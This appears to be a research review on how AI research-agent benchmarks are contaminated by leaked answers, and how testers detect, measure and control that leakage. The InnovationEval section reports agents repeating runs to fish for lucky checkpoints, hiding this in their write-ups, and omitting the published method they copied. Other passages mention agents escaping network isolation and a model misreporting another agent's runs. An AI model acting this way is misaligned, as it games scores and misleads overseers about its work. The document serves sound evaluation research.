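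The best agent in the main experiment, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%, and o1 averaged 13.2%. In a scaffold that stopped it from finishing early, o1 reached 24.4%. These scores are far out of date, and so is the accompanying assessment of leakage through training. Starace and colleagues acknowledged that almost all the papers have code online and that a model might have absorbed it, which would inflate its score. They thought this unlikely for the models of early 2025, because the papers were so recent, but warned that it could affect later ones. All the models that Li and colleagues tested in 2026 have knowledge cutoffs more than a year after ICML 2024. The blacklist can't remove anything those models learned in training, so a PaperBench score for a current model also needs a recall probe.

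### How often agents find answers by searching

Two studies measured how often search agents come across the test itself. Both used exam questions, for which a leaked answer is easy to recognise. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) ran three of Perplexity's search agents on three benchmarks and recorded every source the agents retrieved. They counted a question as contaminated if a source's address showed it was a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, which hosts datasets and models.

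This happened for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. The rate was about 1% for SimpleQA, which tests factual knowledge, and between 1.9% and 4.2% for GPQA, which tests graduate-level science. In some logs, the agent replaced its own answer with the one it had found. Many of the copies came from third parties, who had sometimes removed the marker text that the benchmark's builders included so that developers could filter the benchmark out of training data.

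Han and colleagues then blocked Hugging Face and reran the contaminated questions, and accuracy on them fell by about 15%. This is better evidence than a comparison with the uncontaminated questions, which might be harder. Even if the 15% means percentage points, the effect on the full score for Humanity's Last Exam is small, about 0.5 points (0.034 × 15). But blocking one site leaves any copies on other sites available. When Han and colleagues limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA also fell, which suggests that later pages elsewhere had helped.

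In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked beyond Hugging Face and distinguished three kinds of leak: search results that list a page associated with the benchmark, pages that contain the question or its source but not the answer, and pages that contain both question and answer. They tested Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical questions. The agent found question and answer together for 507 of 2,089 questions (24%) from MedMCQA, which comes from Indian entrance exams, but for 23 of 2,450 (0.9%) from the newer MedXpertQA.

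Finding a leaked answer usually led the agent to answer correctly. On MedMCQA, the agent's current answer was correct 19% of the time when it found a leaked answer and 79% of the time one step later. Finding the question without the answer did not consistently help.

Wang and colleagues report that leakage inflated scores by up to 4%. That figure matches a gap on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent scored 24.83% overall and 20.78% on the questions for which no benchmark-related page appeared. The comparison assumes those questions are as difficult as the full set. The agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, so copied answers added at most 2 points. On MedMCQA, where answers leaked most, the same comparison shows no inflation, because the agent did better than average on the questions without a benchmark-related page. The 4% is therefore a rough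 estimate, and the counts of leaked answers are more reliable.

A high rate of leakage also doesn't always change the score much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so it could have answered nearly all of the questions anyway. On a harder test, the same rate of leakage could affect the score much more.

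Restricting an agent to reputable sources doesn't necessarily prevent leakage. Valyu Deep Research, which appears to search curated collections such as PubMed, had no leaks on the same 100 questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. A search tool that covers only research papers would also be a bad choice for a rediscovery task, because its collection probably includes the target paper.

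Neither study gives a leakage rate for research tests. The rate for a well-known research target could easily be higher than the rate for exam questions, because an exam answer leaks only if someone has posted that question, while a method like Muon appears in many places under its own name.

### A simple log check and what it misses

If the tester saves the text of every page the agent retrieves, a short program can check for copied solutions. Hu, Xia and colleagues (2025) did this in *AGENT2WORLD* for a system whose agents search the web and then write a simulation of an environment, such as a text game, from a description. They had blocked some obvious sources, including the benchmarks' own pages and code, and checked whether solutions had come through anyway.

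For each task, they split the correct solution and all the retrieved text into tokens wherever there was a space, and listed every run of ten consecutive tokens in each. They counted the task as contaminated if the two lists had at least one run in common:

contaminated if (10-token runs in the solution) ∩ (10-token runs in the retrieved text) ≠ ∅

None of the 32, 18 and 101 tasks from three benchmarks had a match. A run of ten matching tokens is unlikely to occur by chance in code, so this is good evidence that the agents had not retrieved near-copies of the solutions.

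The check is much less useful for detecting leaked ideas. Suppose an agent working on the Muon task reads a blog post that advises making the strengths of all directions in the update roughly equal, using a few steps of a Newton-Schulz iteration. The post reveals the method but shares no run of ten tokens with the code. The check can also miss a short exact quotation. The line `a, b, c = (3.4445, -4.7750, 2.0315)` contains only seven tokens by this definition, so a page that quoted it alone would not match. Different spacing or variable names would also break up a longer match.

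Code that the solution shares with the starting script can cause false alarms, so here too the tester should compare only the lines the target added. Matching shorter sequences and searching for distinctive numbers would catch more copies but also flag more pages that contain no copy.

Detecting a paraphrase requires reading for meaning. Wang and colleagues had a language model judge whether each retrieved page provided direct evidence for the answer. On one of their benchmarks, where people had labelled the leaks, the model found 83.3% of them and raised no false alarms. For a research target, the tester could give such a model a plain description of the idea and ask which pages reveal it. This is harder than checking pages for the answer to an exam question, because much of the earlier literature will come close to the idea. The tester should decide before the run which papers count as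 background.

### Choosing a search policy

Cutting off the internet gives the strongest protection and suits rediscovery tasks best, since any description of the target would reveal the answer. Prime Intellect ran its August 2026 speedrun experiment this way. The model usually runs on a company's servers, so "offline" means the agent's commands can't reach the network and the company's built-in search tool is off. Capable agents have occasionally defeated such isolation, so Angulo and colleagues want testers to monitor the boundary itself rather than rely on the agent's own record.

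Blocking internet access reduces realism less than one might expect. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, agents used the internet mostly to install software, which a tester can provide in advance. CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline, while its cybersecurity tests still allow package installation and a list of approved sites. Blocking access is difficult with some scaffolds. The set-up for *SWE Atlas* (2026), a coding benchmark, required internet access, so the developers checked the agents' actions for signs that they had looked up solutions, and recommended disabling access in future versions.

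An offline agent also can't read the literature, although contestants in the speedrun borrowed most of their progress from it. The tester can provide a local collection of papers and documentation from before the target result instead. Wang and colleagues also recommend a closed collection because it gives every agent the same sources. Whoever assembles it has to avoid including the target by accident, and the choice of papers can itself become a hint if the collection is small.

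Limiting search by date and with a blocklist suits replication tasks better than rediscovery tasks. In replication, the agent already has the paper, so the tester mainly has to block the authors' code and other people's versions of it, which a blocklist can cover fairly completely. The agent can still look up a dataset or a library's documentation. For a rediscovery task, the blocklist would have to include every page that mentions the idea.

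Date limits are also inexact. Perplexity's filter relies on each page's date information, and Han and colleagues note that it may let through pages without any. A page can also keep its original date after someone adds new material. The date limit and the blocklist each block some pages that the other misses, and the log check can find some of what gets past both.

A tester can also cut off internet access partway through a task. *ReplicatorBench* (2026), which tests replication in the social and behavioural sciences, gives the agent internet access only while it extracts information from the original study. For a machine-learning paper, the agent could similarly download datasets and packages first, then write the code offline. The tester would still have to check the first stage, because an agent could save the authors' code for later.

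Open search with a review of the transcript, the record of everything the agent wrote and did, is the most realistic policy but offers the weakest protection. It suits questions with no published answers, such as those in the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, and tests of how much an agent can achieve with everything now available. It can also work for a replication task if copying leaves clear traces. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 found a later fix in the history and reproduced it, including the explanatory comments. The reviewing model, GPT-5.4, identified the step where the agent read the fix and gave the case the same grade as a human reviewer.

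In a rediscovery task, the traces are harder to spot, because an agent can pick up an idea from one sentence in a list of search results and implement it in its own way. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes giving the reviewing models a list of known ways to cheat on each benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count. CAISI also combines the judgements of several models, and found that these judgements were more reliable when the models had the intended solution.

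Telling the agent which sources it may not use is worthwhile under any policy, since otherwise one model may treat a lookup as ordinary research while another avoids it. But Angulo and colleagues don't accept such an instruction as a control, because it depends on the agent obeying it. The tester also has to decide in advance how to treat a run that breaks the rule. Suppose 40 of 100 runs succeed and 10 of those successes used a banned source. The success rate is 40% if the tester ignores the violations, 30% if they count as failures, and 33% (30 of 90) if the tester discards those runs. Counting them as failures, as PaperBench does, removes any reward for looking up the answer, but it can understate the ability of an agent that would have succeeded without the banned source.

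## Measuring how much exposure changes the score

A tester can measure the effect of a run-time leak by switching the leak on and off. Gupta and colleagues did this when they ran the same programming tasks with and without the later version history. Exposure in training is harder to measure, because nobody can reliably remove one paper from a finished model. The quantity the tester wants is

exposure effect = the exposed model's score − the score the same model would have had without exposure

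The tester can observe only the score of a model that has been exposed to the target, and has to estimate what the model would have scored without that exposure. A model forgets some of what it trained on, so an average over many tasks mixes targets it remembers well with targets it has forgotten.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

The difference in score between a newer model that has seen the target result and an older model that hasn't usually reflects ability as well as exposure. Both attempt the same task, so its difficulty cancels out, but the newer model tends to be better at programming and planning experiments. Attributing the whole difference to exposure would therefore overstate its effect.

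The alternative is to compare one model's scores on tasks from before and after its knowledge cutoff. This holds the model's ability constant, but the tasks differ. Older results are often easier to reproduce, because software libraries now include them and because researchers tend to find the large, simple improvements first. In the NanoGPT speedrun, Muon saved far more time than later inventions such as Paired Head Attention, so an agent might do better on the Muon task only because a large gain is easier to distinguish from random variation.

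### The difference-in-differences estimate

Economists use a method called difference-in-differences to separate the effect of a policy from changes that would have happened anyway. Applied to leakage, it takes two models and two sets of tasks. The targets in the middle set first appeared between the two models' knowledge cutoffs, so only the newer model can have trained on them. The targets in the late set appeared after both cutoffs, so neither model has seen them. The estimate is

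exposure effect ≈ (newer − older model's score on the middle set) − (newer − older model's score on the late set)

Suppose the models pass these invented shares of the tasks:

| | Middle set | Late set |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 30% | 25% |
| Newer model | 60% (exposed) | 45% |

On the late set, the newer model is 20 points better without any help from exposure. On the middle set it is 30 points better. If it would have had the same 20-point lead there without exposure, the other 10 points are the exposure effect:

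(60 − 30) − (45 − 25) = 30 − 20 = 10

Comparing the two models on the middle set alone would have given a difference of 30 points, and comparing the newer model's two scores would have given a difference of 15.

The estimate assumes that, without exposure, the newer model's lead would have been equally large on both sets. This assumption often fails when pass rates are close to 100%. Suppose the older model passes 80% of the middle set and 40% of the late set, while the newer one passes 95% and 70%. The formula gives (95 − 80) − (70 − 40) = −15, as if exposure had lowered the score. But the newer model could not have led by 30 points on the middle set, because that would have required a pass rate of 110%.

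Using odds (passes divided by failures) avoids such impossible values. On the late set, the newer model's odds are 70:30 and the older model's are 40:60, a ratio of 3.5. The older model's odds on the middle set are 80:20, or 4, so without exposure the newer model's odds should be 4 × 3.5 = 14, a pass rate of 93.3%. It reached 95%, so the exposure effect is 1.7 points. The choice of scale matters much less in the first example, where using odds gives 8.7 points instead of 10. The safest design uses two sets on which the older model scores about the same.

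Errors in the dates also bias the estimate. If the older model saw some of the middle targets late in its training, its score on them is too high and the estimate is too low. The estimate is also too low if the late targets build on papers from between the two cutoffs. Only the newer model was trained on those papers, so part of its lead on the late set comes from exposure to work closely related to the answers. Subtracting that lead removes some of the leakage that the tester wanted to measure.

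Researchers can use a recall probe to estimate the effect of exposure on just the targets that the newer model can recall. If the probe shows that the model can recall 60% of the middle targets, and exposure made no difference to the others, then an average effect of 10 points means an effect of about 17 points (10 ÷ 0.6) on the recalled targets.

The main practical obstacle is the number of tasks. If each set has n tasks and the four pass rates in the first example are independent, then

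standard error = √((0.60 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ n) = √(0.885 ÷ n)

With 20 tasks in each set, the standard error is 21 points, and the 95% interval around the 10-point estimate extends from −31 to 51. Narrowing the interval to ±10 points would take about 340 tasks in each set. PaperBench has 20 tasks in all, and ResearchGym has five. The real error is somewhat smaller if the two models tend to pass the same tasks, but hardly small enough for a benchmark of that size to measure the effect precisely.

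### Giving the answer to a model that lacks it

A more direct method is to run an unexposed model on a task, then run it again on the same task with the paper or a description of the method in its prompt. Zhao and colleagues did this when they gave agents hints about the next speedrun record. Because the model and task stay the same, differences in ability and difficulty don't affect the comparison, and repeated runs on a few tasks can give a usable estimate for those tasks.

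The gain from putting a paper in the prompt is a reasonable guess at the most that memory of it could add, but not a strict upper limit. With the paper in the prompt, a model has every detail and a clear sign that the paper is relevant, while a model that trained on it may have retained only part of it or may not draw on it at all. But a popular method also appears in many programs and discussions, and training on those may be more help in making it work than the original paper would be.

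The best-controlled experiment would train two copies of a model, identical except that only one had the answer in its training data. Wang, Li and colleagues did something similar with benchmark questions in a study of contamination detectors. Only a developer or someone with an open model could do this for a research target. The result would depend on how often the target appeared in the training data, and a small open model might be too weak to attempt the task.

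### MLE-bench in 2024

Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure the effect of exposure in *MLE-bench*, a benchmark of 75 past competitions from the website Kaggle. Contestants on Kaggle compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. They often discuss their solutions publicly on the site, so the AI models being tested had probably trained on some of the answers.

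Chan and colleagues estimated how familiar GPT-4o was with each competition from the average probability it gave to the tokens in the competition's page and popular discussions. They found no correlation between familiarity and score, though the agent should have done better on the familiar competitions if memory had raised its scores. They also rewrote the descriptions of all 75 competitions to disguise where the tasks came from, and the agent scored about as well as it had with the originals.

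The experiment with disguised descriptions is the better of the two because it compares the same model on the same tasks. It shows that the agent did not need the competition's name to reach its score, but it can't rule out that GPT-4o recognised a problem from the data and remembered a solution. The familiarity measure relies on token probabilities, which can also be high for unseen text. Both experiments tested a 2024 model that rarely won a medal, so there were few successes that memorisation could have explained.

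### FIRE-Bench before and after the cutoff

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE-Bench*, compared scores on papers from before and after two models' knowledge cutoffs. Most of their tasks come from studies of how language models behave. The agent gets a research question and the datasets, but has to design the experiments, run them and write a conclusion. A language model then splits the conclusion and the published finding into single claims and checks which ones match. Precision is the share of the agent's claims that are correct, and recall is the share of the published claims that the agent found. The score combines them:

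F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that makes five claims, three of them correct, has a precision of 0.6. If it finds half of the published claims, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.55, or 55 on the benchmark's scale. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 was the best agent in the experiments, which date mainly from August 2025, and averaged 46.7.

To keep difficulty from distorting the comparison, Wang and colleagues rated each of their 30 main tasks on three scales: how many steps the study design requires, how carefully it has to control for other causes, and how complex the analysis is. They rated the tasks without regard to the agents' scores. The table gives the average F1 and the spread between tasks, with the number of tasks in brackets.

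| Model and cutoff | Difficulty | Published before | Published after | Advantage of older papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 1 June 2024 | Easy | 58.9 ± 1.9 (2) | 42.1 ± 21.4 (5) | 16.8 |
| | Medium | 31.9 ± 9.0 (5) | 33.6 ± 16.8 (8) | −1.7 |
| | Hard | 15.4 ± 4.6 (2) | 24.8 ± 8.8 (8) | −9.4 |
| GPT-5, 30 September 2024 | Easy | 62.3 ± 17.3 (6) | 61.6 ± 0.0 (1) | 0.7 |
| | Medium | 44.5 ± 15.1 (7) | 23.1 ± 23.8 (6) | 21.4 |
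| | Hard | 22.6 ± 14.8 (5) | 31.0 ± 4.4 (5) | −8.4 |

Older papers have the higher average in three of the six rows, and newer papers in the other three. Wang and colleagues conclude that older papers have no consistent advantage. They say they found no strong sign of contamination, which doesn't prove there was none, and note that the groups are small and the training dates uncertain.

The groups are so small that even a large effect could have gone unnoticed. For GPT-5 on medium tasks, the advantage of 21.4 points has a 95% interval from about −7 to 50, which is compatible with no effect or with one as large as the score itself. The ± 0.0 for GPT-5 on easy tasks looks precise only because the group contains a single task, on which the model's three runs had a standard deviation of 33.6 points. When Wang and colleagues added ten tasks from computer vision and the analysis of neural networks,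 the advantage on medium tasks shrank from 21.4 to 6.9 points.

The comparison also undercounts the hard papers older than o4-mini's cutoff. It counts two, but four of the 11 papers rated hard had preprints before June 2024. One of the four, on whether models' explanations help people predict their behaviour, had been public since July 2023. When the hard tasks are sorted by first preprint, o4-mini averages 26.6 on the older papers and 19.4 on the newer ones, whereas the original comparison had the newer papers ahead. Neither gap is large compared with the spread between tasks, so the direction of the effect remains unclear.

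Because o4-mini and GPT-5 ran in the same scaffold, the scores for individual tasks also allow a rough difference-in-differences estimate. Four of the 30 papers had their first preprint between the two cutoffs, for example one on when step-by-step reasoning helps language models. On these, o4-mini averaged 32.2 and GPT-5 averaged 47.6. Another 12 papers appeared after both cutoffs, and there the averages were 24.7 and 28.8:

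(47.6 − 32.2) − (28.8 − 24.7) ≈ 11

This suggests that exposure raised GPT-5's score by 11 points, but the 95% interval runs from about −18 to 40. With four tasks in the middle set, the method can't distinguish a harmless leak from a serious one.

Wang and colleagues also argue that the design of the tasks limits the benefit of memory, because an agent that has seen the paper must still write code, run it and draw conclusions from the output. This argument is less convincing because the score depends only on the final conclusion, not on the experiments. For example, one task asks how a model's accuracy varies with the position of the relevant information in a long text. The published study found that accuracy is highest when the information is at the start or the end and lowest when it is in the middle. An agent that remembers this well-known finding can state it whatever its own experiment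 showed. OpenAI's Codex scored 91.7 on this task, which could be because it remembered the finding or because the task is easy.

GPT-5 scored zero on a paper about racial bias in medical reports, even though the preprint had been online for months before the model's training cutoff. The original researchers removed every mention of race from the patients' notes and then added back a single race label, so that the notes differed only in that label. No agent used this design. Either the models had not retained the study, or they didn't connect it with the question.

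### InnovationEval

The most recent evidence comes from InnovationEval, an evaluation by the research group Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes its first results. Its one target so far is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method from a January 2026 paper. In SDPO, a model acts as its own teacher and learns from its earlier mistakes. Developers apply post-training methods after a model has learned from a large body of general text.

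The agents had to develop a new post-training method that would beat a strong existing baseline. They had to come up with the idea, implement it, analyse the results, and keep improving the method until they succeeded or gave up. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, each got 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Owen and Bye then calculated how much of SDPO's improvement each agent had achieved:

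share of the gain = (agent's score − baseline score) ÷ (SDPO's score − baseline score)

Newer models came out before Owen and Bye had finished their write-up. These models had probably been trained on the SDPO paper, so Owen and Bye ran them as well to see whether exposure to the answer made the task easier. In a separate experiment, they gave Fable 5 the text of the paper.

| Model | Access to the SDPO paper | Result |
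|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 35% of the gain at most, 15% after adjustment |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | No gain |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably in its training data | The highest score of all, but below SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably in its training data | Below SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5 | The text of the paper | Below SDPO in every run |

Sol's 35% overstates its method's performance, because the method made training much slower, and a slow method can score higher just by training for longer. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar training times and counted only the parts of Sol's method that were within the scope of the task, the share fell to 15%. Even that small gain seems to have come from existing methods that Sol knew, though not from the target paper.

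Both unexposed models exaggerated their results. When they made no progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). According to the transcripts, both models recognised that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol left them out of its write-up. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, or pursuing the score at the expense of the task, but they can't tell how much was deliberate and how much was confusion.

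Suppose the baseline scores 50, SDPO scores 60, and repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of five runs of a method no better than the baseline will score about 51.2 on average, which looks like 12% of SDPO's gain. If an exposed model repeats its runs and an unexposed one doesn't, comparing their reported scores would attribute this luck to exposure. Owen and Bye therefore left such improvements out of their assessment.

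Owen and Bye found evidence of memorisation in how the newer models worked. Astra built its method from a partial re-implementation of SDPO and searched the starting code for the name "SDPO" as it worked. Its write-up did not mention SDPO or any other earlier work. They believe that memorisation accounts for most of Astra's score. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO, but gave up after several experiments went badly. It then presented another change as its main new idea, although that change contributed little to its score.

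Knowing where Astra's method came from isn't enough to determine the exposure effect. Without SDPO, Astra might have adapted some other method, as Sol did, and achieved part of the gain that way. The exposure effect is Astra's score minus the score it would have achieved without SDPO, so it is smaller than Astra's whole gain unless Astra would otherwise have gained nothing. Sol's score is a poor estimate of what Astra would have achieved without SDPO, because Astra is a stronger model in general. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra has 166 points on Epoch's index of overall capability, Fable 5.1 has 164 and Sol has 162. The same analysis puts Fable 5.1 ahead of Astra on software engineering, by 167 to 164. Better programming therefore probably doesn't explain why Astra scored higher than Fable 5.1 on the SDPO task, but the two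 models may also differ in how much they remember and how soon they give up.

The two experiments with Fable 5 avoid this problem because the model stayed the same. It achieved none of SDPO's improvement without the paper and less than all of it with the paper, so access to the paper raised the score by less than the full improvement. Owen and Bye had expected the text to help more than partial memory would. They infer that agents still have difficulty both finding ideas and carrying them out.

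These results come from only one target, SDPO. If SDPO is unusually hard to implement, exposure could have helped much more with another paper. Some of the speedrun's improvements only required switching to a newer library, so an agent that remembered one of those would have had little left to do. A difference-in-differences estimate also requires at least one more task, based on a method that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026, with Sol and Astra both attempting it under the same conditions. If Astra beat Sol by as much on the new task as on SDPO, its advantage would probably come from general ability. A much smaller lead would suggest that memory had helped with SDPO. Owen and Bye plan to add more targets and repeat the test.

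### Why strong agents may gain more

To succeed at a rediscovery task, an agent has to come up with a good idea and then make it work. In a simplified model,

chance of success = chance of having the idea × chance of making it work

If exposure affects only the first factor, then

exposure effect = chance of making it work × (chance of having the idea with exposure − chance without)

The invented numbers below show what this implies for three kinds of agent.

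| Agent | Chance of making the idea work | Chance of having it without exposure | Chance of having it with exposure | Exposure effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak at both | 10% | 5% | 90% | 8.5 points |
| Good programmer, poor inventor | 80% | 10% | 90% | 64 points |
| Good at both | 90% | 80% | 95% | 13.5 points |

An agent that can't implement a paper's idea gains little from remembering it. As agents become better programmers, the same memory raises their scores far more, and a leak that was harmless one year can be the main influence on scores the next. The effect shrinks again only once agents can find comparable ideas without having seen them. In a replication task, the agent already has the idea, so memory helps mainly by supplying code or practical details that the paper leaves out, which would make a working implementation more likely.

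The first row of the table fits the speedrun agents that did worse with a hint than without one, and the ResearchGym agents that failed even when they had the core idea. InnovationEval tested much stronger models. Fable 5.1 apparently recalled SDPO but could not make it work, while Astra got the highest score from a partial version. These results are consistent with current models moving from the first row towards the second, but two models and one target are too few to establish a trend.

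FIRE-Bench has less bearing on this question because an agent can score there by stating a remembered finding, so even a weak programmer could benefit from exposure. GPT-5's apparent advantage on tasks from before the cutoff was larger than o4-mini's for medium tasks and smaller for easy ones, but the errors are too wide to rank the two models. The MLE-bench result comes from a time when agents could make little use of what they remembered. A tester can't rely on these older null results for a current agent that completes most of its implementations, and needs a new comparison with unexposed tasks.

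## Tracing how the agent reached its solution, and reporting it

An exposure effect is an average over many tasks or runs. To judge a single success, the tester also has to find out where the ideas in the solution came from. The agent's write-up may not say. In InnovationEval, for example, GPT-6 Astra left out the published method it had built on. The tester therefore has to work from the transcript, the files and the experiment logs.

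### Working back from the final solution

The tester first compares the final program with the starting one and lists every change that could affect the score. Each change then goes through four steps:

1. Find its first appearance. The search should cover the idea's name, its formula, any distinctive numbers and plain-language descriptions, because an agent may use an idea before naming it.
2. List what the agent had read by then, including web pages, code files, its own notes and messages from other agents.
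3. Follow the experiments from the first mention to the final version, noting which results led the agent to keep or change the idea.
4. Remove the change from the final solution and run it again.

The tester can then label the idea as imported, adapted or invented, as METR did for the human records. For agents, the tester needs one more label, "no visible source", for ideas that appear in the transcript before the agent has read anything that contains them.

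Few published experiments include enough material to trace how an agent reached its solution. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, the archive of its May 2026 runs, does. Its ledger lists 10,428 runs with their results. The archive also includes the training scripts each agent generated, its notes on papers and a dated log of its reasoning. A tester can look up a result in the ledger, find the script behind it, and search the log for when the agent proposed the change.

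People can't read 10,000 logs without help, but models make mistakes when they read them. Claude wrongly reported to Prime Intellect that Codex, the other agent in the experiment, had never repeated a result with different random seeds during one phase. Claude's search had missed the repeat runs because of their file names. When a model reports that an agent never read a certain source, someone should check how the model searched.

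### Three borrowed ideas

In the step-counting version of the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants may change only the optimiser, the training schedules, the initial weights and some other settings. In May, Prime Intellect ran Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) on it for about two weeks. Claude Code reached 2,930 steps and Codex 2,950, against a human record of 2,990. Both agents could read the contest's record files and its current pull requests.

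Prime Intellect traced three ideas through the first wave of runs, marking when each first appeared in a source the agent could see, when the agent turned it into a plan, and when the agent first tried it. All three modify Muon by adding a step before or after its Newton-Schulz iteration.

*NorMuon* (2025) adds a separate, adaptive learning rate for each neuron after the iteration. *MuonEq* (2026) instead normalises the rows or columns of the matrix before the iteration. The third idea, Contra-Muon, comes from Nilin (2026), in *Contra-Muon and Soft-Muon*, and subtracts some of the original gradient from Muon's update:

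update = (1 + c) × Muon's update − c × (gradient ÷ strength of its strongest direction)

A direction that starts with r times the strength of the strongest one ends up with a strength of about (1 + c) − c × r. With c = 0.5, the strongest direction stays at 1, while one that was a tenth as strong rises to 1.45. Contra-Muon therefore makes the weaker directions stronger than the dominant ones, whereas Muon makes them equal.

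Codex got NorMuon from a subagent, a helper agent it had launched to do research, and tried it early. Claude took longer. About 14.6 hours into its run, it read scripts from other versions of the speedrun and listed four tricks, including NorMuon. It tried a less demanding trick first and came back a few hours later to NorMuon, which was next on the list.

NorMuon gave Claude a modest gain, so Claude started another subagent. The subagent found MuonEq in the public pull requests and described it as the counterpart of NorMuon that is applied before the iteration. The two ideas are closely related, but Codex took about 74 hours to get from its first NorMuon run to its first MuonEq run.

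Claude found Contra-Muon only because it had stopped working and Prime Intellect restarted it. Neither agent reliably checked for new pull requests while it was running, but after the restart Claude fetched Nilin's pull request and code. Prime Intellect intervened about 100 times in all, mostly just to check on progress. A record of where ideas came from should include any intervention that changed what the agent read or tried.

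| Idea | First public | How Claude found it | In Claude's 2,930-step solution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NorMuon | October 2025 | Scripts from other speedruns | A light version is present but switched off |
| MuonEq | March 2026 | A subagent that read pull requests | Not among the listed components |
| Contra-Muon | 4 May 2026 | Pull request and code, after a restart | Yes |

All three ideas count as imported, but their publication dates affect how sure a tester can be of how the agent got them. Contra-Muon came out ten days before Prime Intellect published its results, so Opus 4.7 can't have learned it in training. NorMuon had been public for about half a year, and both models may have known it already. Claude's log shows that it read a script containing NorMuon, but prior knowledge could have helped it pick NorMuon out of a long program. Codex's subagent may have read the paper or remembered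 it, so the tester would have to open the subagent's own transcript.

An agent's account of its sources can also be accurate. In a thank-you note to the contestants, Claude called Nilin's work "literally the backbone of my v3 stack" (its final solution), which is consistent with the logs.

### Removing one component at a time

An idea can take up much of a transcript and contribute nothing to the final score. To measure what a component contributes, the tester removes it and leaves everything else in place:

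contribution = steps needed without the component − steps needed with it

Prime Intellect pruned all of the main solutions in this way, using about 5% of the runs. For Claude's final solution, it also let the agent readjust some settings. This saved about 20 steps, because some of the components had been slowing training. Claude's lead over the human record was only 60 steps, so about a third of it came from pruning. On their own, the agents kept adding components and rarely tested whether the old ones still helped.

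Removing components one at a time can understate their contribution when two of them do the same job. Suppose a solution needs 2,930 steps with all its components, 2,935 if only component A or only component B is removed, and 2,990 if both are removed. Each one appears to save 5 steps, although together they save 60. Related components should therefore also be removed together.

Chance variation limits what these tests can detect. In its later experiment, Prime Intellect accepted a record only if the average loss of eight runs was below 3.27859, not just below the target of 3.28. It estimated that a solution would clear this bar by luck alone about once in a thousand attempts. If the losses follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation between runs must then be about

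(3.28 − 3.27859) ÷ 3.09 × √8 ≈ 0.0013

where 3.09 is the number of standard errors that chance exceeds once in a thousand times. A comparison of eight runs with the component and eight without has a standard error of half that, 0.00065. A component that changes the loss by less than about 0.0013 is therefore hard to distinguish from one that does nothing.

### When every idea had to be new

After the first wave, Prime Intellect ran a second one in which every idea had to pass a novelty check. Known methods and changes of settings did not count. Neither agent found a new idea that improved on the baseline.

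This is evidence that the agents' success depended on borrowing, though the wave had only 335 runs, compared with 2,770 in the first, according to Prime Intellect's archive. The agents also sometimes tested a new optimiser without first readjusting basic settings such as the learning rate, so they may have rejected some good ideas because they tested them badly. Prime Intellect suspects that they gave up on some promising directions too early.

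The rule also excluded new combinations of known methods, which were the agents' main strength. Two months later, in the talk *the era of (auto) research*, Prime Intellect engineer Bakouch (2026) said that the agents had combined papers cleverly but had not produced a new optimiser or mechanism. Bakouch had expected more from them.

### The offline runs of August 2026

For its August comparison of 18 models, Prime Intellect gave each of the 153 offline runs a machine with eight H200 processors for up to about nine days. The agent could see only its own folder, the dataset and the installed Python software. A program logged all outside traffic and allowed only calls to the model. Prime Intellect cut off the internet partly because it suspected that the agents in May had concentrated too much on existing pull requests.

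The best result was Claude Fable 5's 2,726 steps. Prime Intellect expresses it as a share of the gap between the starting script and the human record:

share of the gap = (3,290 − 2,726) ÷ (3,290 − 2,600) = 564 ÷ 690 ≈ 81.7%

The two reference points for this percentage don't follow the same rule. The contest accepted the starting script at 3,250 steps, but the script needed 3,290 to pass Prime Intellect's stricter test. The human figure of 2,600 comes from a pull request that the contest had not yet accepted, and Prime Intellect does not report testing it the same way. If that solution also needed 40 more steps to pass, the percentage would be 564 ÷ 650, or 86.8%.

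The human record also changes quickly. The same 2,726 steps would come to 188% of the gap if measured against the May record of 2,990. Reports should therefore give the number of steps, the human record and its date with every percentage.

Fable 5's result also benefited from selection. Prime Intellect started most models at least three times, compared the runs after about 24 hours and continued the most promising one. Two runs of the same model in the same scaffold typically differed by about 54 steps at that point, or 8% of the gap.

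Prime Intellect does not say whether the models had seen the answers in training, only that their knowledge cutoffs differ, which limits their access to certain papers. It reports no test of whether the models could recall the answers. Fable 5 had probably not trained on the step-counting contest's records or on Contra-Muon, because Owen and Bye treated it as unexposed to a paper from January 2026, and *Leaderboard*, a results list from a workspace for agents, dates the contest's first baselines to 26 April 2026. The model could still have learned NorMuon and the records of the original, timed speedrun.

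Bakouch described keeping the agents offline as a way to measure how well a model does research using only the knowledge in its weights, so the restriction was not meant to exclude memory.

Subtracting one experiment's results from the other's would not measure how much the human records helped, because too much else changed between the experiments.

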